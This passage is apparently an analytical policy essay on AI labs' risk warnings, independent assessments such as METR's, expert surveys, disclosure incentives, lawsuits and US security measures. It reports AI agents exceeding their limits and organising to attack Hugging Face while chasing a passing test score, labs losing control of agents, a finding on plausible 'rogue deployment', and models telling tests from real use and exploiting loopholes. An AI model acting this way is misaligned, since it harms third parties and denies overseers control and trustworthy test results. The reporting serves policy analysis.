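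The incident is much stronger evidence about whether today's agents stay within their limits than about whether future ones will kill everyone. The agents were trying to get a passing score, a modest goal compared with power over humanity, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Someone who regards misaligned AI as an ordinary engineering fault would also expect models to cheat on tests. The incident doesn't confirm Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet, because he made that forecast two months later with the incident in mind. But it makes the forecast less far-fetched, because a swarm had organised itself and attacked a real company.

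Other companies share OpenAI's problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge. "Plausibly" and "minimal" limit that finding, but METR also documented dozens of actual incidents across the major companies.

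Good behaviour in a test is less informative than bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release, so a model passing a safety test should reassure officials only slightly.

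### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

Coxon accused the labs of racing towards AI that improves itself, and Amodei wants a speed limit on such systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for early signs of self-improvement. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, but didn't try those models.

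METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

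AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured. Benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to messier work. Employees' impressions are an even poorer guide to the pace of development. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may yield nothing useful.

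METR also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true of that figure but didn't show how close it was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

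The gap mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, as saying that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

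This was the second time METR had found Anthropic's reassurance too strong. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

Critics who say that Anthropic always exaggerates the danger have to explain these two reports. They could answer that the company has a reason to understate the danger in a risk report, where it is justifying its decision to carry on, and to overstate it in an essay calling for new laws. If so, officials should be more sceptical of its general warnings than of its admissions, and most sceptical of its reassurances.

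### What assessors may see and publish

Readers cannot check much of the November finding for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms have varied considerably between assessments.

| Assessment | What the assessors saw | What the company could do | What it removed |
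|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 records of agents' work and the message board, over six days on site | Redact non-public information beyond the outline of the terms | Little of importance without saying so, but it allowed only 30 direct quotations of agents' reasoning |
| Misalignment risk, Anthropic, October 2026 | The company's internal risk report and nothing else | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Nothing |
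| AI-driven research, Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews, over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, though METR could say where this mattered | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The veto is the most troubling of these powers, even though Anthropic didn't use it and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. If a company can block a review, the public sees only the reviews the company allowed, and may never learn that another was blocked. Redaction does less harm as long as the assessor can say that something is missing.

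Both companies have since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and dropped its veto over their reports, but kept the right to make narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

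METR kept control of its conclusions in the November assessment, but the redactions hid internal figures that readers would need to check much of its reasoning. Without them, readers have to decide how far to trust METR. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for someone who thinks faster progress is dangerous, but it would be equally convenient for a company protecting its lead.

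METR faces its own pressures. It took no payment from either company, but it accepted free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in OpenAI's case, and it depends on their goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting. One member of METR's Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Such pressures would mostly soften METR's criticism, which makes the criticism it did publish more believable.

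Companies also choose what outsiders may examine. According to Bot Mutiny, METR was to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have helped show whether the company acts on its warnings.

### What experts expect

For extinction itself, the only outside evidence is what informed people think will happen, and their answers depend heavily on the question.

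For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When the experts assumed practical precautions, their average estimates were still above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24.

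The study's definition of a catastrophe falls far short of the companies' gravest warnings. It included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The 18 risks include economic and social harms that could cause losses that large without threatening civilisation, let alone humanity. Saeri and colleagues caution that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easier to quantify, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The categories also overlap, so adding the probabilities together would count some harms more than once.

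The method affects how much weight the experts' agreement deserves. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. That process clears up misunderstandings, but it also means the 272 experts' final answers aren't independent.

Katja Grace and colleagues asked about extinction more directly in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others only about cases where humans had lost control of AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that contains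 it. The two groups were different people, but the gap suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate and that the wording affected their answers.

The survey gives Hubinger's warning some support. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. But the typical researcher was less worried than Hubinger, giving 5% for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, while he gave more than 10% for extinction in the next decade alone. The answers are also three years old, and AI has advanced enormously since.

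People who specialise in AI may not be the best forecasters of what it will do to the world. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3%. Superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Neither group has a record of forecasting extinction, so the eightfold gap doesn't show who was right. An official's estimate will therefore depend on whether the official asks AI experts or superforecasters.

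The people who answer such questions also select themselves. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues approached took part, and someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense may be less willing to spend hours on a Delphi study of it. AI safety specialists also share much of the background that made Anthropic's researchers likely to agree. Financial motives explain less, since Constantin reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and that researchers at OpenAI, a rival with no reason to promote Anthropic, also backed his warning.

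The *International AI Safety Report* has a broader range of contributors, including advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues assess risks including loss of control, misuse and harm to jobs. They think progress could plausibly stall before 2030, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. METR's finding makes a dramatic speed-up look more likely than it did when the report came out in February.

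Its contributors include the well-known sceptics Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who helped to write it, and Arvind Narayanan, who was a senior adviser. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the three call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They expect the pace at which people and organisations change to determine how quickly AI affects the world.

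They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Nearly all the evidence from outside testers comes from tasks with checkable answers. AISI can check whether a model has taken over its network, cryptographers can verify the attack on HAWK, and METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. If the chasm persists, models could keep setting records on such tests for years without becoming able to take power from people. The test results will have been an early sign of what Coxon and Hubinger fear if the chasm closes.

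## Will companies stop warning if their words are used against them?

Governments depend on the labs for much of what they know about AI's dangers. METR could study how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up only because Anthropic gave it access, and the public learned what Mythos Preview could do from Anthropic itself. If a government punishes the most candid lab first, the others have a reason to say less, and officials may hear about the next dangerous capability too late.

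Suppose a lab finds that its new model can do something dangerous. Publishing the finding would gain it 2 units of goodwill from customers and regulators, while a government sanction would lose it 50. If publishing brings a 2% chance of the sanction, the expected loss is 1 unit, which is less than the gain, so the lab publishes. At 10%, the expected loss is 5 units, so it stays silent. The break-even point is 4%, so a government can deter labs from publishing even if it rarely punishes them for it.

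A lab's decision to publish should depend on how much publishing adds to its risk of being sanctioned. Suppose publishing carries a 10% chance of sanction, but staying silent carries an 8% chance because officials might discover the capability anyway. Publishing then adds only two percentage points, and the lab should publish after all. A state can therefore get more information by raising the risk for labs that stay silent, as well as by lowering it for labs that disclose.

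The example also assumes that every finding is equally likely to provoke a sanction. In practice, a lab risks more by reporting a frightening flaw than a minor one, so officials would lose the information they need most.

EFF, a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, thinks the Pentagon's sanctions "sent a clear signal that companies must adhere to the government's wishes". That signal is about obeying the government more than keeping quiet about risk, since a lab could sign the contract the Pentagon wanted and still talk about extinction. The June export order is a better example of warnings backfiring. EFF says Anthropic had fed public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release, and that models with similar hacking abilities were not covered by the controls. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to release such a model without calling it dangerous.

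### When silence looks like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers may reveal even unflattering facts about their products, a process known as unraveling.

In a simple example, five labs have tested their models, and each has a different danger rating from 1, the mildest, to 5. Each lab can publish its rating or say nothing, but can't fake it. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 3. The labs rated 1 and 2 publish to look better than that. Customers now assume that the silent labs average 4, so the lab rated 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 4.5, so the lab rated 4 publishes. Only the lab rated 5 is still silent, and customers can infer its rating from its silence.

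Punishing labs for speaking can stop this process partway. Suppose the risk of punishment harms a lab that publishes as much as looking 1.2 points more dangerous would. The lab rated 1 still publishes, followed by the lab rated 2. But publishing would make the lab rated 3 look only one point less dangerous, moving it from 4 to 3, so it stays quiet, as do the two more dangerous labs.

Unraveling also requires customers to know that the labs have run the tests. If they don't know, they may think a silent lab has nothing to report, and a lab that fears bad results can protect itself by not running the tests.

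Customers may not be suspicious enough either. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the change, all the low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the fattier ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels, so shoppers apparently hadn't fully understood what a missing label meant. A regulator can be more suspicious than a shopper, and can also order the labs to publish.

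### What companies must disclose

California already does this to some extent. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to issue a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A lab can therefore break the law with a false reassurance as well as with a false alarm. A similar law in New York is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

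The penalties are small compared with what a lab might lose by being candid. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, but EFF says the Pentagon's sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if no court had stepped in. Even a 2% chance of losing $300 million has an expected cost of $6 million.

The threat of investor lawsuits under securities law probably gives companies a stronger reason to warn. According to a chart published by Mills, Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

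Officials can also demand answers about a particular incident. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) announces that Rob Bonta has subpoenaed the company as part of his investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Bonta says OpenAI had admitted to his office by November that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also complains that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says its efforts to understand the problem have been extensive and transparent. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to answer such questions narrowly.

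### How courts treat a company's own words

Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statements aren't hearsay when its opponent uses them against it, even if they weren't damaging when made. The rule also covers what employees say about matters within the scope of their job while they're employed. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, so his post about extinction might be usable as evidence against the company in a federal case, even though he gave the estimate as his own. That provision wouldn't cover anything Coxon wrote after leaving.

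Rule 407 treats safety improvements differently. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim generally can't use the improvement to prove that the company was negligent or that the product was defective. The victim may use it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the company denies it. In a federal case about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's earlier warnings about AI hackers could help show that it knew of the danger, but the plaintiff couldn't use any stronger barriers OpenAI built afterwards to prove that it had been negligent.

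The rules differ partly because a warning before an accident shows what the company knew while it could still act, whereas a repair afterwards may show only what it learned from the accident. The English judge Baron Bramwell made the point about repairs in 1869, when he rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". A party can also fairly be held to its own words because it can explain them in court.

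The other reason for Rule 407 is to avoid discouraging repairs. This is a weaker argument for protecting labs' warnings, because a warning, unlike a repair, helps only if somebody acts on it. Companies also already have a legal reason to warn, because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knows about.

Several federal appeals courts have held that Rule 407 protects a repair but not the investigation that led to it. If an AI lab writes a frank account of how its agents escaped, people who sue the lab may be able to use that account as evidence.

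### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California and Florida sued OpenAI in state courts, which have their own versions of these rules. Both states used the company's warnings, but in different ways.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June over suicides, shootings and other harms that he links to ChatGPT. A section of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that both defendants knew of the dangers and ignored them. It begins with Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and mentions the guns, gold and gas masks he had stored in case AI attacked. It then quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes".

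Altman's remark, made before OpenAI existed, is poor evidence of what he knew about ChatGPT. The GPT-4 report is far more relevant because it describes a fault in a real product. A company's lawyers therefore have more reason to cut a careful technical admission than a dramatic forecast.

Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT. The two claims are compatible, because telling an interviewer that AI may end the world doesn't tell parents what a chatbot might say to their child. On the part of the case about two shootings, OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police, Action News Jax reported. Eight more states sued in October. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. That accusation depends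 more on the company's reassurances than on its warnings.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", mainly because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI had spent almost ten years warning about cyberattacks that use AI, while assuring the public that it had appropriate safeguards. Bonta therefore uses the warnings to suggest that OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm and to make its assurances look misleading. An OpenAI spokesman said in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. That may be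 a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but if the whole industry knew about the problem, the attack was easier to foresee.

A few days earlier, four non-profit groups had gone further and asked a California court to act against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes warnings from all five companies and comments, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." One of the warnings came from Anthropic, which had told investors just two days before the complaint that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

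The plaintiffs also sued Meta, although they quote a much milder statement from Mark Zuckerberg, that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". Plaintiffs who sue every lab, whatever it has said, do little to make speaking riskier than staying quiet.

### Knowing about a hazard and being an enemy

In these cases, the plaintiffs use a company's warning as evidence of what it knew, and ask a court to penalise or stop its conduct. A company that kept quiet in public but discussed the same danger in internal emails could be in much the same position once the emails came out. A company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

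People who already regard the company as hostile interpret the same words differently. Ingram quotes Dean Ball's observation that many people in Washington saw the release of Mythos, so soon after the Pentagon dispute, as "a move against the United States Government". To them, Anthropic's announcement of a dangerous model looked like a show of strength. Better safeguards can't dispel that suspicion and may confirm it, because they leave the company in control of a powerful tool.

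American constitutional law also distinguishes between punishing speech and using it as evidence. Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use a person's speech as evidence of motive or intent. A court can therefore consider a lab's warnings when it decides whether the lab was careless, even though officials may not punish the lab for giving them.

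### Should a warning bring immunity?

Lawmakers could encourage candour by protecting companies from lawsuits over dangers they had disclosed. But a company could then announce that its product might kill people, sell it anyway, and use the announcement as a defence when somebody died. Tobacco companies gained partial protection of this kind. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets blocked claims that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, though smokers could still sue for fraud.

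Aviation has a narrower arrangement. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Similar terms for AI would encourage labs to report near misses promptly and still leave them liable for real damage.

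### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some of the most useful warnings come from employees, who have more to fear from their employer than from the government. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI didn't say what the information was.

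The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

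Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company may enforce such a rule more eagerly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders can't judge without seeing what the three shared. In November OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations a continuing role inside the company. This is some evidence that it didn't want to keep evaluators out, but it announced the role only after the dismissals had become public.

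The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because an employee who doesn't know which message to METR was unacceptable may send METR fewer messages.

California's act would probably not reassure that employee. It protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not if they report it only to an independent evaluator such as METR.

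### Have the labs softened their warnings?

There is no public evidence that any lab has softened its warnings since June 2026. Anthropic's warnings became starker, with Amodei's September forecast about a swarm of agents and the November passage about insurance. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei in September that the industry should slow down.

This is only weak evidence against the incentive argument. Six months is a short time, and Anthropic spent part of it preparing to sell shares, when securities law gave it a strong reason to disclose risks. Outsiders can't count the findings a lab decides not to publish. The labs may also have concluded, reasonably, that the government punished Anthropic for refusing its demands rather than for issuing warnings.

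*How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports a Financial Times word count in which five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 from OpenAI. Repeating this exercise could show whether companies have begun to warn less. But the count could rise even if the labs disclosed fewer useful details, because general warnings carry little legal risk and specific admissions can end up in a complaint. If the lawsuits make companies more guarded, the change will probably appear first in the technical reports on new models, where lawyers may cut admissions like the one Florida quoted from OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

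## Which government measures could the warnings justify?

Besides suing a lab or refusing to buy from it, a government could respond to the lab's warnings by testing its models, guarding it against spies, taking it over, or forbidding anyone to build superintelligence. Each measure needs different evidence to justify it, and officials may overlook these differences once they see AI as a threat to national survival.

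### How a danger becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitisation in a 1998 book. Someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, an audience accepts the claim, and exceptional measures then seem justified. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an audience's acceptance shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not whether the danger is real.

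A study of 25 texts about AI from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press found two ways of talking about security. Some texts describe a threat from an adversary, which suggests secrecy and emergency powers. Others describe a risk with many possible causes, which suggests monitoring, safety margins and ordinary regulation. The study puts the 2023 extinction statement in the first group because it mentions extinction and places AI beside nuclear war. That reading seems strained, since the statement names no enemy and also compares AI to pandemics, which governments handle largely through public health.

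The 2023 statement is about protecting humanity, whereas a defence ministry protects one country from others. When security officials take up a warning about AI, they tend to look for an adversary. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times. But if AI itself is the danger, officials may instead see the companies that make it as the adversary, including a lab that asked the state to treat AI as a threat to survival. The theory explains how this could happen to Anthropic, but the Pentagon's memo is poor evidence that it did, because its complaints are about contract terms.

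Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025 that people who predict securitisation help to bring it about, because others adapt their proposals to the policy they expect. He thought several groups had reasons to predict it. Leading labs could gain a privileged relationship with the government that newcomers couldn't match, defence contractors could win business, and safety advocates could interest Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product. Leicht saw little sign of securitisation at the time. Trump, for example, talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks when he presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI.

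In *Locked Down*, published in August 2026, Leicht wrote of securitisation that "this will happen". By his earlier argument, this prediction makes securitisation slightly more likely. He seems aware of this, because he declines to describe the most aggressive versions in detail. But he points mostly to events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and this weakens his earlier argument, since a government that learns of AI agents attacking companies will probably react whatever anyone has predicted. Predictions may still affect how it reacts, for example by making an intelligence agency seem the natural choice to take charge.

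### From dismissal to early access

The Trump administration at first rejected government review of AI models before release. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that made developers of powerful models share their safety tests. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

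Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Anthropic's model Mythos Preview with changing officials' minds. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements.

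Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI testing on 21 May and had invited technology executives to watch. He postponed the signing after lobbying by David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). He signed a milder version on 2 June, which cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026).

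*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, does not name any AI company or cite any company's warning. Its stated reason is that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing.

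The test covers only hacking, so a model could go unreviewed even if it could help someone make a pathogen or was likely to evade human control. Most of the extinction warnings are about those two dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

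The scheme was also less voluntary than it looked. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models. Leicht thinks that after the June export order, no sane developer would release a frontier model without asking first. In August the White House decided to share the finished rules only with a select group of companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. CBS News (2026) reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the rules were still unpublished on 10 September.

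In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the rules published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Officials have a good reason to hide the hacking test, since companies could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. That reason doesn't justify hiding the procedure, which a start-up needs to know as much as Google does.

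Trump's remarks in the autumn were mixed. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September, days after the Anthropic researchers' posts, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Around the end of the month he hosted AI executives, who he said had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October he put Clayton in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Reuters, Trump told reporters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

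Nothing in this record suggests that forecasts of extinction influenced US policy. Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos probably did, although the NSA could soon evaluate the model itself.

### What a government would have to show

The table lists the measures from mildest to harshest, but the order is rough because a brief takeover might harm a company less than a permanent ban on its main line of research.

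| Measure | What the government must show | General warning | Capability disclosure | Evidence of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and reporting | Models may have dangerous abilities that officials can't otherwise see | Can be enough | Strong support | Not needed |
| Protection from theft and espionage | Theft would do serious harm, and someone capable is likely to try | Weak support | Shows the harm but not the thief | Not needed, though careless security strengthens the case |
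| Limit on one model's release | This model would add to existing dangers, and its safeguards are too weak | Not enough | Needed, from the company or a tester | Not needed |
| Compelled cooperation | National defence needs the product and can't get it by ordinary contract | Almost irrelevant | Shows that the product is useful | Not needed |
| State ownership | Private control is dangerous, the state would do better, and milder measures would fail | Supports the first point at most | Supports the first point at most | Helps if it is common across labs |
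| Ban on superintelligence | Building it carries an unacceptable risk, and other countries would comply | Supports the first point | Weak support | Weak support |
| Exclusion of one firm | This firm is unreliable or hostile, and milder measures would fail | Not enough | Seldom enough | Usually needed |

To tell whether a measure protects a lab or targets it, we can ask whether the measure would still make sense if everyone agreed that the lab was loyal and careful. Protecting the lab from spies would make even more sense. Testing would still make sense, because careful engineers also make mistakes. Excluding the lab would make sense only if it refused to supply something the government needed.

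### Testing the models and guarding the labs

Testing is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, so a general warning can justify it, especially when researchers outside the companies share the concern. Officials can also require testing without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that drug and aircraft makers already have to report test results under ordinary politics. They think a government would probably need to securitise AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability.

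The Congressional Research Service lists bills that would go beyond the June order, including one to require evaluation of certain models before release. It warns that developers can decline to join a voluntary scheme, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Making the scheme compulsory would fix only the first problem. The reviews would also put sensitive details about frontier models on federal computers, which hackers might target.

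Some people object to any review by security agencies. The Internet Governance Project, a digital policy research group, recalls that the US government classed encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. It thinks the real danger is the militarisation of AI, and that Anthropic's account of the risks reinforces an American habit of seeing AI as a weapon against China. Platformer describes a related fear that an administration could refuse to license models whose answers it considers "woke".

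These are good reasons to limit what reviewers can do with their findings. A tester who can only publish results has much less opportunity for abuse than an official who can block a release without explanation. Leicht supports a bill called the FRONTIER Act partly because it provides for independent evaluators, whose expertise would make it harder for intelligence agencies to claim that only they understand the models.

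Advocates of tighter security want the government to give the labs more help as well as impose stricter requirements on them. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that companies can't defend themselves alone against Chinese intelligence. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For the riskiest ones, he wants audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and rules that treat the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He presents the spending as a joint investment by the government and the labs.

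A disclosure of what a model can do supports Arnold's case better than a general warning, because a stolen model is dangerous only if it can do something valuable or harmful. Officials would also need evidence about who is likely to steal a model, which they are better placed to gather than the labs. Protecting models from theft could help other countries too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that if the United States made labs guard their models from China, the models would also be harder for criminals to steal.

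The main drawback is secrecy. Arnold has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he thinks the danger from rival states outweighs them here. If a model's abilities were classified, METR might be unable to publish its findings, and the government could tell outside experts that they lacked the secret facts. Clearances could also exclude many foreign researchers, as the June export order briefly did at Anthropic.

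The US government has moved somewhat towards Arnold's position. In a memorandum dated 5 June, Trump told defence and intelligence officials to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technology. The government was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time. These positions are consistent, because a stolen Claude model would be dangerous even if the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic.

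### Holding back a single model

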